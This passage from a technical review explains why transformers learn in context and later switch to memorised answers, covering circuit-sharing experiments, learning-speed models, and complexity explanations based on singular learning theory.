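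The researchers call this hybrid "context-constrained in-weights learning". It's a sensible way to memorise in this task because the right label is always one of the two shown, so the network never needs to find it among all 12,800.

From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network could use either the labels in the context or the labels it had stored. The test with swapped labels showed which method dominated. The network first followed the labels in the context, then was evenly divided, and finally followed the stored labels.

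### How the two methods share a circuit

Suppose the network has learned that character X has label 24 and Y has label 25. It now sees a drawing of X, the label 24, a drawing of Y, the label 25, and a new drawing of X.

For in-context learning, the network uses an induction head. The first layer copies information about each drawing to the label after it, so label 24 also holds information about X, and label 25 about Y. The second layer compares the new drawing with this information, finds the match at label 24 and copies that label.

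In the hybrid, each label attends to itself in the first layer, and no longer to the drawings. The first layer probably replaces the label with something like a typical drawing of its character, learned during training. As before, the second layer compares the new drawing with the representation at each label and copies the label that matches. If the experimenter swaps the two labels, an induction head outputs 25, because that label now follows the drawing of X, but the hybrid still outputs 24.

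The team's best guess is that labels turn into typical drawings, though they say this is hard to verify directly. They have much firmer evidence that the second layer stays the same. They saved the network at many points during training and recombined its layers. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, the behaviour, including the rise and fall of in-context learning, was almost unchanged after the initial flat phase. When they instead froze the first layer at some point in training, the balance between the two methods stayed where it was from then on, so the switch happens in the first layer.

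In the two-layer network, the hybrid depends heavily on the first layer's input to the second. An attention head compares the current item with keys and copies values. In another experiment, removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys reduced the hybrid's accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Doing the same for values reduced it to 59.3%. Yet a network with just one layer learns the hybrid equally well and never learns in context. The two-layer network seems to have built the hybrid on a structure that it also uses for in-context learning.

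### How the hybrid helps in-context learning and then displaces it

Because the two methods share a layer, progress on one can help the other. To test this, the team trained networks on sequences in which the labels changed every time, so only in-context learning could succeed. The networks got stuck on a long plateau, even though in-context learning had no competition. When the team gave them the second layer from a network that had ended up with the hybrid, they learned quickly.

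That second layer might have helped only because its network had once learned in context. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with a network trained on data that only the hybrid could solve. Its second layer still helped, but only if they took it between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Before then it was too undeveloped, and afterwards it had probably become too specialised.

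Timing also mattered when the hybrid-only network was switched to the ordinary training data, where both methods work. If the switch came early, in-context learning appeared for a while and then faded. If it came late, in-context learning never appeared, because the fully formed hybrid left nothing for it to improve.

The hybrid doesn't seem to need in-context learning in order to form. When the team prevented the first layer from attending to previous items, which made in-context learning impossible, the hybrid still formed on roughly the normal schedule. They also considered whether the network might start out close to an in-context solution by luck. They found the three first-layer heads responsible for in-context learning and restarted training from the same initial weights with those heads switched off. In-context learning still emerged after a small delay, with other heads taking over.

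These results explain why the paper's title uses "coopetition", a business term for rivals that also cooperate. The two methods cooperate in the second layer and compete for the first. In-context learning occupies that layer first because it forms faster, and the hybrid replaces it because the hybrid eventually achieves a lower loss.

### A minimal mathematical model

The team condensed this story into a small model with four vectors, a, b, c and d, which gradient descent adjusts towards target values a*, b*, c* and d*. The loss is

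L = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

with

E₁ = ‖a* ⊗ b* ⊗ c* − a ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

E₂ = ‖d* ⊗ b* ⊗ c* − d ⊗ b ⊗ c‖².

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and ‖ ‖² sums the squares of the results. E₁ is the error of in-context learning and E₂ is the error of the hybrid. Each error depends on a product of three vectors, so a method works only when all three of its parts are right.

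Both methods use b and c, which represent the shared second layer. The vectors a and d represent the two ways of using the first layer, and the last term in the loss penalises having both at once. In the simulations, a has 20 entries and d has 160, which makes the hybrid slower to learn. The constant μ makes in-context learning slightly worse in the long run. Suppose μ is 0.1, as in the simulations, and a method that hasn't formed has an error of 1. Perfect in-context learning without the hybrid then gives a loss of (0 + 0.1) × 1 = 0.1, while the perfect hybrid without in-context learning gives (1 + 0.1) × 0 = 0.

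In most simulations, in-context learning forms quickly and its error falls. But a loss of 0.1 remains, so d keeps growing, and the penalty then drives a back to zero. This reproduces transience, but that isn't strong evidence by itself, because the researchers built the sharing, the difference in speed and the long-run advantage into the model. More impressively, the model also produced an effect they hadn't looked for. Just as in-context learning was nearly complete, the hybrid briefly got worse before improving again. They then found the same small setback in the transformer's own loss curves.

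The model also makes the testable prediction that in-context learning should persist if μ is 0, because it forms first and, in that case, is just as good as the hybrid in the long run.

### A setup in which in-context learning persists

To make μ smaller in a real network, the team needed to know why in-context learning was worse than the hybrid. They suspected the cause was that in-context learning compares the new drawing with another drawing of the same character, which varies from one sequence to the next, whereas the hybrid compares it with a fixed stored label. They therefore made the new drawing an exact copy of the one in the context, the change that lets in-context learning persist. Each character still had 20 different drawings across the training set, so recalling its label was no easier than before.

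In the swapped-label test, the network ended up following the context every time. The experiment is a good test of the explanation because both the choice of which data property to change and the expected result came from the model.

The result carried over to the 12-layer setup of the 2023 study, but the evidence there is less conclusive. In-context learning takes much longer to fade in the larger network, and even with ordinary data it hadn't fully faded by the end of these runs. With exact copies it showed no sign of declining, though it might still decline with longer training.

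In-context learning never emerged in the small network when it used either of two common position encodings, perhaps because previous-token heads were too hard to learn. When the team added feed-forward blocks and used only five drawings per character, in-context learning disappeared and then came back, so they avoided claims about the final behaviour of small networks with feed-forward blocks.

### Transience without an induction head

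The layer that changes when a transformer goes from generalising to memorising differs between tasks. In classification, the second layer stays the same while the first switches from attending to the previous item to attending to the current one. On Markov chains, both pair-based circuits attend to the previous state in the first layer, but they differ in whether the second layer selects matching positions or averages over all positions. Gibson and colleagues didn't test whether this shared first step helps either circuit to form.

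Explanations that depend on a particular circuit are harder to apply to the urn task of Wurgaft and colleagues. Only the colour counts matter in that task, so the network doesn't need to record the order of the balls. The single-state circuits on Markov chains extract the same kind of information as colour counts by averaging over the sequence. Gibson and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer, which can't form an induction head. It still showed both single-state behaviours, generalising and memorising, but neither of the pair-based ones.

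The urn task therefore doesn't require an induction head, yet networks trained on it also show transience. Wurgaft and colleagues compared only outputs, so their maps don't show which circuits these networks use. Still, a shared induction head is unlikely to be the general cause of transience. Sharing may explain why in-context learning appears so readily in the classification task, but the loss of generalisation across all these settings needs an explanation that doesn't depend on the circuit, such as how quickly each solution forms or how much the network has to store.

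## Explanations from the speed of learning

When two circuits can both reduce the loss, the one that forms first removes much of the error that would otherwise train the other. On this view, what a network does at a given point in training depends mainly on how fast each circuit learns. Adding tasks slows memorising but has little effect on how fast the generalising circuit forms.

The idea grew out of work on why in-context learning appears so suddenly. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, used a minimal attention-only network to reproduce the data effects found in earlier studies, such as the effects of burstiness and the number of classes. He also studied the long plateau in the loss and the sharp drop that ends it. The plateau matters for the speed view because the network can make progress on memorising during it.

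### Two circuits that reduce the same error

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) examines whether transformers generalise only because they run out of room to memorise. In its classification task, each item is a random vector of 63 numbers with a fixed label, +1 or −1. A sequence shows 100 labelled items and then an exact copy of one of them without its label. Because the labels are already joined to their items, the model doesn't need the first step of an induction head, so one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network is enough.

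The network recalled labels and never learned to use the context when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 items. When the set had far more, the network used the context and didn't recall labels. Close to 10,000, some runs ended up recalling labels and others using the context, with few in between.

To explain this, they built a simpler model in which the two circuits share no weights. A feed-forward network sees only the final item and produces a score from memory, z_mem. An attention head compares the final item, x, with the items in the context and produces a second score, z_ctx. The prediction depends on the sum:

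P(label is +1) = σ(z_mem + z_ctx)

z_ctx = w × Σⱼ aⱼℓⱼ, with aⱼ proportional to exp(β xⱼ·x).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any score into a probability (a score of 0 becomes 0.5). The label of item j is ℓⱼ, and its share of the attention is aⱼ. The number β sets how strongly attention favours similar items, and w sets how much the copied labels count. In-context learning needs both to be large. When β is 0, the matching item gets 1% of the attention, the same as each of the other 99. When β is 5, it gets about 60%, because its weight is e⁵, or about 148, and each of the others has a weight of 1.

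Both numbers start near zero. Early in training they change as follows, where n is the number of labelled items in the context:

dw/dt = (c₁/n)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/n) w e^β.

The important quantity is c₁, the average probability that memory alone gives to the wrong label (c₂ is a related number between 0 and 1). At the start of training c₁ is 0.5. Once memory gives the right label a probability of 0.99, c₁ is 0.01, and both equations run fifty times slower. Memorising therefore slows in-context learning, even though the two circuits share no weights and their scores are added together. In-context learning has almost no effect on memorising until it has formed, because the attention head contributes so little to the predictions before then.

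The equations also account for the sudden onset. β hardly grows while w is small, but the larger β becomes, the faster both grow.

### How long each circuit takes

If memory never improved, c₁ would stay at 0.5 and in-context learning would form after a time

T ≈ n√(2π) e^(−β₀),

where β₀ is the random starting value of β. In the model's arbitrary units, T is about 251 for 100 items and β₀ = 0, and twice that for 200 items. The exponential means that modest differences in the starting weights can produce large differences in timing, including a long tail of runs in which in-context learning forms very late.

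When memory does improve, each further step of training contributes less. Nguyen and Reddy measure this with an effective time,

I(t) = 2∫₀ᵗ c₁(t′) dt′,

which runs at full speed while c₁ is 0.5 and nearly stops once memory is nearly perfect. In-context learning forms when the effective time reaches T. The total effective time available, I(∞), is a measure of how long the network takes to memorise its training set, so in-context learning forms only if T is less than I(∞).

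This condition can distinguish a lack of storage from a difference in speed. If the network could not store all the items, c₁ would never reach zero, I(∞) would be infinite, and in-context learning would always form eventually. The same would happen if some items were so rare that the network never finished learning them. To find out which case applied, Nguyen and Reddy trained feed-forward networks on their own, with no context, on between 500 and 50,000 items. I(∞) was finite throughout, so these networks had enough room. It also followed a scaling law:

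I(∞) ∝ D^ν, with ν ≈ 0.7.

Ten times as many items therefore take about five times as long to memorise. Setting T equal to I(∞) gives the diversity threshold, D*:

D* ∝ n^(1/ν) e^(−β₀/ν).

The predicted exponent is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so doubling the context length should raise the threshold about 2.7 times. When the researchers varied the context length in the original transformer, they measured an exponent of 1.41. This strongly supports the theory, because the prediction came from networks that had no context to vary.

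Several other predictions held in the same transformer. The median time at which in-context learning formed grew in proportion to n, as it did in a two-layer transformer. About 250 runs with 9,666 items, a number close to the threshold, split into a group in which in-context learning formed early and a group in which it never formed. The theory explains the split by the shape of I(t), which rises quickly and then flattens, so a run either reaches T during the rise or never reaches it.

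The least obvious prediction is that balancing the labels in the context makes in-context learning fail more often. The context includes a labelled copy of the final item, so that item's label is slightly more likely than not to be the majority label. This weak correlation pushes w upwards, as in-context learning requires. When the researchers gave every sequence exactly 50 labels of each kind, the correlation disappeared and many more runs failed to learn from context.

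### Transience in the two-circuit model

Once in-context learning has formed, the loss in the model is approximately

c₃e^(−w) + λw²/2.

The number c₃ starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as memory improves. The second term is regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and λ is its strength. The loss is lowest when

w e^w = c₃/λ.

The simulations use a penalty of λ = 0.001. While memory contributes nothing, c₃ is 1 and w settles at about 5.2. In-context learning then leaves only about half a percent of the error that would drive memorising (e^(−5.2) is about 0.005), so memorising continues at a tiny fraction of its earlier speed. As it continues, c₃ falls. The best w is 0.57 when c₃ reaches 0.001, and 0.09 when c₃ reaches 0.0001. By then the small gain from copying labels no longer outweighs the penalty, and in-context learning fades.

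In this account, slow memorising explains the long delay, but the penalty causes the decline. Without the penalty, w keeps growing and in-context learning lasts. The one-layer transformer also showed transience when the researchers penalised its attention weights more heavily than its feed-forward weights.

This is hard to reconcile with Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, in which penalising large weights preserved in-context learning. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that a penalty on a whole network affects both circuits in ways that are hard to separate. Their model agrees better with the later finding that in-context learning persists when the final image is an exact copy of one in the context. Nguyen and Reddy's sequences always contain an exact copy, so it makes sense that they needed an additional reason for the decline.

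### A gate between two circuits

Gibson and colleagues applied the speed view to Markov chains. They treat the network's prediction as a mixture:

prediction = θa + (1 − θ)b.

Here a and b are the probabilities that two circuits give to the next state, and the gate θ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each circuit counts. Training raises θ when a is larger than b and lowers it when b is larger, so the circuit that gave the actual next state a higher probability counts for more. The gate also scales the gradient, which determines how much each weight changes. If the circuits have separate weights, a's gradient is multiplied by θ and b's by 1 − θ.

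Suppose a generalising circuit gives the correct state a probability of 0.6, a memorising circuit gives it 0.4, and θ is 0.5. The mixture gives 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The gradient for θ is the difference between the two probabilities divided by the mixture, (0.6 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.4. With a step size of 0.5, θ rises by 0.2 to 0.7. Even if neither circuit has changed, the mixture now gives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, and the loss falls to 0.62. The generalising circuit's multiplier has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, and the memorising circuit's has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. Relative to the prediction error, the generalising circuit's gradient has therefore grown, and the memorising circuit's has shrunk by 40%.

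If the gate changes faster than the circuits do, a small early lead can decide which circuit forms, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

### The lower boundary, near 94 chains

In these experiments, the network first generalises from single states. It then starts memorising from single states if there are few chains, or forms an induction head and generalises from pairs if there are more. Gibson and colleagues place the boundary between these two outcomes near D = 94. They counted an induction head as formed if the second layer's attention to the positions an induction head should select exceeded 0.45 at any point in training.

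In 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains from different starting weights, the induction head either formed early or had not formed after 50,000 steps, with few cases in between. Classification shows the same two-peaked pattern, and a race with a sudden finish would produce it.

They also changed the speed of each circuit separately, with four runs per change. To slow the induction head, they cut the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth. This doesn't change what the network computes from a given set of weights. The boundary roughly doubled, even with ten times as many training steps. To speed up memorising, they gave the second feed-forward block the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence, and the boundary rose about tenfold. Control runs confirmed that each change affected the timing of the intended circuit and had little effect on the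 other.

Slowing the induction head is a cleaner test than supplying the chain's identity, because it changes only the speed of learning. Supplying the identity also makes memorising more accurate in the long run, since the network no longer has to work out the chain from the states it has seen. Speed may therefore account for only part of the tenfold shift.

A similar problem affects the comparison between small and large D. As the number of chains grows, single-state frequencies distinguish them less reliably. Gibson and colleagues calculated that, with enough chains, the ideal single-state memoriser performs worse than G even on the training chains. So near the lower boundary, adding chains makes this kind of memorising slower and less useful. The slowed-gradient experiment shows that speed affects the position of the boundary, but not that speed alone determines it.

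Above the boundary, the time the induction head takes to form doesn't depend on D, which is what the speed view requires. It does depend on the length of the sequence. When the network predicts only the state that follows a sequence of n states, the theory gives a time proportional to n/log n, and experiments with small transformers matched this. With more elaborate training methods or position encodings, the time doesn't follow the formula exactly.

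### The upper boundary, near 7,000 chains

With more than 94 chains, a network that has formed an induction head may still switch to memorising later. Gibson and colleagues measured the delay from the sharp drop in loss, when the induction head forms, to the point where the training loss falls below G's. A network can't get below G's loss on the training chains without memorising something about them. The delay grew steeply with D, roughly as

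delay ∝ (D₂ − D)^(−γ), with γ ≈ 2 and D₂ ≈ 7,000.

Going from 1,000 to 4,000 chains halves the distance to D₂, from 6,000 to 3,000, so the delay given by the formula becomes four times as long. At 6,500 chains it would be 144 times as long as at 1,000, and at 7,000 it would be infinite. The researchers infer that a network with more than 7,000 chains would never switch to M.

This boundary is an extrapolation, and the loss of the large-D networks was still falling slowly when training ended. A second estimate came from the share of chains on which the network did measurably better than G. The researchers projected this share to the end of learning for each D and found that it declined beyond about 256 chains. A straight line through the projected values reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates roughly agree, but the second extrapolates from values that are themselves extrapolated.

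Gibson and colleagues attribute the upper boundary to limited storage, and a rough count makes this plausible. Each chain has 90 probabilities, so 7,000 chains require 630,000 numbers, but a network with the dimensions they give has only about 90,000 weights. The count doesn't give an exact limit, because a network might store the chains imprecisely.

To find out which component limits capacity, they used the minimal network from their work on task vectors, which has only an encoder for pairs, an averaging step and a decoder. They searched for the largest D at which this network still had a lower training loss than G. Adding a layer to the encoder barely changed this maximum, but removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers cut it about tenfold. The maximum also grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, for vectors with fewer than 100 entries. The main difficulty therefore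 seems to be recovering the transition probabilities after identifying the chain.

These runs lasted 400,000 steps, so a network that memorises extremely slowly would look the same as one without enough capacity. A deeper decoder might learn faster as well as store more. The experiment is good evidence about which component limits memorising, but weaker evidence that the limit is permanent.

The classification results don't contradict a storage limit on chains, because although Nguyen and Reddy's networks could store 50,000 items, each item required only a choice between two labels. If the limit on chains is real, it would be a concrete cause of the kind of permanent threshold that Raventós and colleagues proposed for regression. The explanation based on learning speed would then apply below the limit, and storage capacity would determine what happens above it.

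### A selector that compares errors

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, describe the competition in terms of accuracy. (This is a different team from the one behind the 2022 Omniglot experiments.) Their model has an in-weights predictor g, an in-context predictor h and a selector α:

prediction = α × g(item) + (1 − α) × h(context, item).

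The selector can take a different value for each input. In the ideal version, α is 1 wherever g has the lower expected error on new data or the two errors are equal, and 0 elsewhere.

The in-weights predictor is a table with one entry per item, learned by counting labels. If there are two labels and an item has had the same one in all m of its examples, the paper's standard estimate gives that label a probability of (m + ½)/(m + 1). The in-context predictor takes a weighted average of the labels in the context and gives similar items more weight. The theory limits how sharply this predictor can focus, so irrelevant labels always have some influence and its error can't fall to zero.

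For example, suppose the context has eight labels, one of them wrong. If the limit on focus is 1 in the paper's units and h reserves a probability of at least 0.001 for each label, h's loss can't go below about 0.020. The table's loss on an item is 0.288 after one example of it, 0.047 after ten, and below 0.020 from the 25th. If h's loss is at its minimum, the selector switches to the table for that item at the 25th example, which comes early in training for common items and late or never for rare ones.

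A real network can't measure its error on data it hasn't seen. Chan, Chen and colleagues prove that the selector can still do about as well, in the long run, as the better predictor for each input. Training adjusts the selector after each example, using the two predictors' losses on it. These losses are a fair test because both predictors made their predictions before learning from that example.

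The researchers tested the theory on two-layer transformers with five common classes, which supplied 90% of the final items, and five rare ones. The context held one labelled example, which was relevant 90% of the time. Networks trained on more data relied less on the context, and this change happened with less data for common classes than for rare ones. At intermediate training-set sizes, the same network recalled the labels of common classes but took those of rare classes from the context. With 95 rare classes instead of five, in-context learning persisted at larger training-set sizes but still disappeared eventually. When the researchers doubled the noise in the items, which makes recall harder, it persisted at every size they tried, up to about a million examples. Experiments with Omniglot data gave similar results, and fine-tuning a language model on a few facts also made it rely more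 on stored answers.

These experiments compare separate networks trained on different amounts of data for the same number of steps, whereas the original demonstration of transience by Singh and colleagues followed one network over time. The context was also irrelevant in a tenth of the sequences here, but useful in every sequence that Singh and colleagues used. Chan, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't settle the case in which both methods can be equally accurate. In some of their experiments of that kind, in-context learning persisted or coexisted with recall.

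### How starting weights affect the outcome

The models of Nguyen and Reddy and of Gibson and colleagues reduce each circuit to a few numbers. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, prove that a real transformer's training can be described this simply for a class of attention-only transformers and tasks. These tasks include the copying that an induction head performs.

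Their description uses elementary operations, such as looking one position back or matching an item with a partner learned in training. If a network's starting weights are combinations of these operations, gradient descent keeps them that way. A few coordinates, one for the strength of each operation, then describe training that may involve millions of weights. All the components can change together, unlike in theories where one component is trained while the rest stay fixed.

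Within this framework, Musat and colleagues prove that the statistics of the data affect the competition between in-context and in-weights learning. They also studied a transformer that could solve a task with any of several in-context circuits. Its starting weights determined which circuit formed, and sharp boundaries separated the starting weights that led to different circuits. This fits the two-peaked outcomes in the other experiments, where networks with identical data and slightly different starting weights formed different circuits.

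The proof covers networks whose weights start in the simplified form. In experiments, the researchers observed other networks moving towards this form, but they did not prove that this happens.

### Whether speed explains the loss of generalisation

A difference in speed explains why G can appear before M, but not why a network would later lose G. In the gate model, if G forms first, the gate moves towards it and the memorising circuit's gradient shrinks, which should help G persist.

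The network switches only if the memorising circuit, M, becomes the better predictor. Suppose G has reached its limit and gives the correct state a probability of 0.6, with θ at 0.95. M still gets 5% of the gradient, so it improves slowly. When its probability passes 0.6, a − b becomes negative and θ starts to fall. M's gradient then grows, which speeds up the switch. How long the switch takes depends on the speed of learning, but it would never happen if M could not get past 0.6.

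The other theories also depend on more than speed. Nguyen and Reddy add a penalty for maintaining in-context learning, and Chan, Chen and colleagues assume that its error cannot fall below a certain level. The exact-copy experiment supports this reading, because in-context learning persisted in the small network once recall had lost its long-run advantage.

The assumption of separate circuits also has limits. In Nguyen and Reddy's equations, memorising can only slow in-context learning, so it should form fastest when there is nothing to memorise. But with no labels to store, the two-layer network of Singh and colleagues was slow to learn in context unless it received a layer from a network that had memorised. The difference may come from the architecture. The attention head in the one-layer model can match items on its own, whereas the two-layer network has to coordinate two layers, and memorising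 can prepare one of them.

The speed view also leaves the speeds themselves largely unexplained. Gibson and colleagues derived the induction head's formation time from the statistics of the chains. But Nguyen and Reddy knew of no theory that would predict how memorisation time grows with the number of tasks, so they had to measure the exponent, which was 0.7.

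## Explanations from the complexity of the trained network

G may appear first because it is simpler than M, and disappear later because M fits the training data better. On this view, simplicity matters most early in training, and fit matters more as training continues. But the loss function in these experiments measures only prediction error, so any preference for simplicity would have to come from something else.

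### Whether predicting the next item rewards simplicity

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) argue in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that next-item prediction itself favours simplicity. They start from data compression. If a predictor gives the next item a probability p, an efficient code can record that item in −log₂ p bits, so better predictions give shorter records.

In a scheme called prequential coding, the sender and the receiver start with the same learning method. Both predict the first item, the sender transmits the code for it, and both update their predictions before the second item. Because the receiver can repeat every update, the sender never has to transmit the rule behind the data. The total length is

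code length = Σᵢ −log₂ P(item i | items before i).

Suppose 100 draws from an urn with 80% red balls yield 80 red and 20 blue. Someone who already knew the mix would need 72.2 bits to record the sequence. G needs 75.5 bits, 3.3 more, because it has to learn the mix along the way. Rules that take more examples to learn add more bits. To get a short code, a learner therefore has to find a rule that fits the data and is simple enough to learn quickly.

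The code length is also the training loss summed over the sequence, apart from the base of the logarithm. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that next-item training teaches a network to fit simple rules to its context.

They compared this kind of training with a control in which the network had to predict an item that was already in the context, so it was rewarded only for fitting data it had seen. Both networks first had to compress the context into a short vector, which kept the control from looking up the answer. The tasks were linear regression, sums of sine waves and the code-breaking game Mastermind. With short contexts, the next-item network made smaller errors on new data, especially on the harder tasks. With long contexts the difference disappeared, as the theory predicts, because plenty of data rules out needlessly complicated rules. Familiarity with the kind of task also matters.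 GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did worse on Mastermind than a baseline that only reports how often each answer has occurred.

But the argument doesn't explain why a network trained on few tasks would learn G, because M has the shortest average code on the training tasks. M only has to identify which of the D tasks produced the sequence, which takes at most log₂ D bits. With two urns, that is 1 bit, compared with 3.3 bits for G in the example.

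The sum leaves out the length of the learning method's description, which for M includes all D stored tasks. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge this length but rely on training with many datasets to keep it small. A preference for G over M must therefore come from the complexity of the network itself.

### How singular learning theory measures complexity

Watanabe's singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. The learner in this theory considers every possible setting of the weights, and its posterior is the probability it gives to each one after seeing the training data. M and G are also Bayesian, but their hypotheses are about which task produced a sequence.

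A solution such as G corresponds to a region of weight settings. The region's total probability depends on how well its best setting predicts and on how many nearby settings predict almost as well. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure the second factor with a number, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. When ε is small,

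V(ε) ∝ ε^λ, roughly.

Lau and colleagues give two examples, each with two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so halving ε halves the volume. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, λ is ¼, so halving ε leaves 84% of the volume. In the second case, either weight can change freely while the other is zero, so the loss constrains the weights less tightly. A solution with a low λ is therefore simple in the sense that it doesn't require precise weights. In classical statistical models λ is half the number of weights, but in neural networks it can be much lower.

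After n data points, settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum have lost most of their probability. The volume that still counts is about V(1/n), or n^(−λ). If L is the average loss per data point, the fit contributes a factor of e^(−nL). Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy of the solution:

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n.

The solution with the lowest free energy has nearly all the probability. The fit term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with the logarithm of n, so fit outweighs complexity once n is large enough.

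Suppose G's loss is 0.01 higher than M's, and M's λ is 50 higher than G's.

| n | Cost of G's worse fit (0.01n) | Cost of M's complexity (50 log n) | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | G |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | Equal |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | M |

The switch from G to M comes at about n = 54,500, and it is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At n = 50,000, G is about e⁴¹ times as probable as M, but by n = 60,000, M is about e⁵⁰ times as probable as G. If increasing the number of tasks halves the loss gap and doubles the λ gap, the switch moves to about n = 248,000.

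### Comparing training paths across task diversities

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues used this theory in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) to explain transience in regression, where G is ridge regression and M is dMMSE. Their main network had two layers and 2.65 million weights. Each task had 8 coefficients, each sequence had 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.125. They trained for 150,000 steps on 1,024 new sequences per step, with no penalty on large weights. They varied D from 1 to 32,768, and also trained one network with a new task in every sequence.

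All the networks started from the same weights. Each set of training tasks contained all the smaller sets, so one task belonged to every set. This let Carroll and colleagues compare all the networks on the same 512 sequences from a task familiar to each of them.

At 2,203 points during training, they recorded a network's 16 predictions on each of these sequences, which gave a list of 8,192 numbers each time. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these lists vary most, to all the networks and training times together. This produced a two-dimensional map on which each training run traces a path. The first direction mostly tracks progress in training. The second roughly separates G from M, even though the researchers hadn't included either predictor in the analysis.

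With very few tasks, the path runs straight to M. With 16 to 128 tasks, it bends towards G before turning to M, and the bend gets larger as D increases. Networks trained on 362 or more tasks go to G and stay there, and those trained on 182 or 256 end up between G and M.

The map captures only 27.5% of the variation in the predictions. Principal component analysis can also produce curved paths from random movement, so a bend alone is weak evidence. Carroll and colleagues trust this one because the path turns away from G when the error on new tasks is lowest, which was at step 2,570 with 16 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128.

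In Carroll and colleagues' explanation, the course of training depends on the number of tasks. With few tasks, M fits much better than G and is also simpler, so training goes straight to M. With an intermediate number, M still fits better but is more complex, so training reaches G first. With many tasks, M fits only slightly better and is much more complex, so the switch from G to M should come very late. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal had earlier suggested that simplicity might explain why G appears first. To explain why G later fades, Carroll and colleagues added that fit matters more as training continues.

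### What the complexity estimates show

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for these transformers, so Carroll and colleagues estimated it with the method of Lau and colleagues. Starting from the trained weights, a sampler repeatedly follows the gradient of the loss, adds random noise and pulls the weights gently back towards the starting point. The estimate comes from the average loss at the points it visits:

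estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights).

The factor nβ sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. Carroll and colleagues set it to 30, so an average rise of 0.1 in the loss gives an estimate of 3 for λ. If small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, λ is high.

Lau and colleagues checked this method on networks without nonlinear steps, for which mathematicians have worked out the exact values. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. Ordinary networks have no exact value to check against, so Lau and colleagues instead compare networks trained in similar conditions.

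The results of the regression experiment fit this explanation. The λ estimates for networks trained on many tasks settled at the value for the network trained on unlimited tasks, which Carroll and colleagues take as G's λ. For networks that ended near M, λ rose with D and passed G's at around the D where transience begins. The loss gap between the two ideal predictors also shrank as D increased.

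Above 32 tasks, the estimated λ of the networks near M stopped rising, although M has more to store with every added task. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate M incompletely. At the end of training, the sampler also hadn't fully settled for the networks with the fewest tasks, which supply some of the estimates of M's λ. The crossing is still encouraging, but these problems make its exact position uncertain.

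*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) followed λ through the training of a regression network with unlimited tasks. Carroll and colleagues did the same for their networks. At some of the smaller intermediate values of D, λ jumped at about the time error on new tasks was lowest, as a switch from G to M would require. At the larger intermediate values, the jump was faint or absent.

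A fall in λ across all the networks late in training may have hidden it. Hoogland and colleagues had seen a similar fall while many weights in the network's normalisation layers shrank to zero. The free-energy formula allows λ to fall if the loss stays the same, but they regard a full explanation of these falls as an open problem.

### Which parts of the explanation are quantitative

Carroll and colleagues measured losses and estimated λ, but used the formula only to predict the order of events and how it changes with D. They didn't calculate when a network should switch.

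The formula implies a rough numerical test. Suppose n is the number of training sequences so far, and the lowest error on new tasks marks the switch. With 16 tasks, the switch came after about 2.6 million sequences, which requires the λ gap to be about 180,000 times the loss gap per sequence. With 128 tasks, it came after about 15 million, so the ratio would have to be about 910,000, or roughly five times larger. Since the estimates of M's λ level off above 32 tasks, much of that growth would have to come from the shrinking loss gap.

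Some of the numbers needed for a full test are missing. No network ends near M when D is high, so nobody can measure M's λ there. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring complexity from the compressed code for M and G. λ also depends on the data, so the value for G from networks trained on many tasks may not apply to a network trained on 64 tasks. The formula also drops smaller terms, which Carroll and colleagues assume cancel out. These terms matter most when n is small, as it is early in training, when G appears.

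The formula also implies that M should eventually win at every finite D, because n grows faster than log n. Yet networks with 362 or more tasks stayed at G. Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons:

- The networks may not have had enough capacity for M. Smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds, but 362 tasks amount to only 2,896 coefficients, in a network with 2.65 million weights. If capacity is the problem, the difficulty is probably in using the stored tasks and not in storing them.
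- Training may have been too short. However, for networks near the threshold, error on new tasks was lowest at around step 30,000, long before the end.
- The late shrinkage of weights may have made the networks less able to change.
- Training may simply not follow Bayesian learning closely enough for the prediction to hold.

### Whether gradient descent behaves like Bayesian learning

The last possibility affects the whole explanation. A Bayesian learner compares all settings of the weights at once, so its probability can move to a distant region as soon as the free energy there is lower. Gradient descent changes a single setting slightly at each step. Its speed depends on the learning rate and the slope of the loss, and neither appears in the formula.

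However, the speed at which a network learns each solution can matter. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the induction head on Markov chains, the boundary between memorising and generalising moved. Free energy alone predicts no shift, because the loss and λ of every solution stayed the same.

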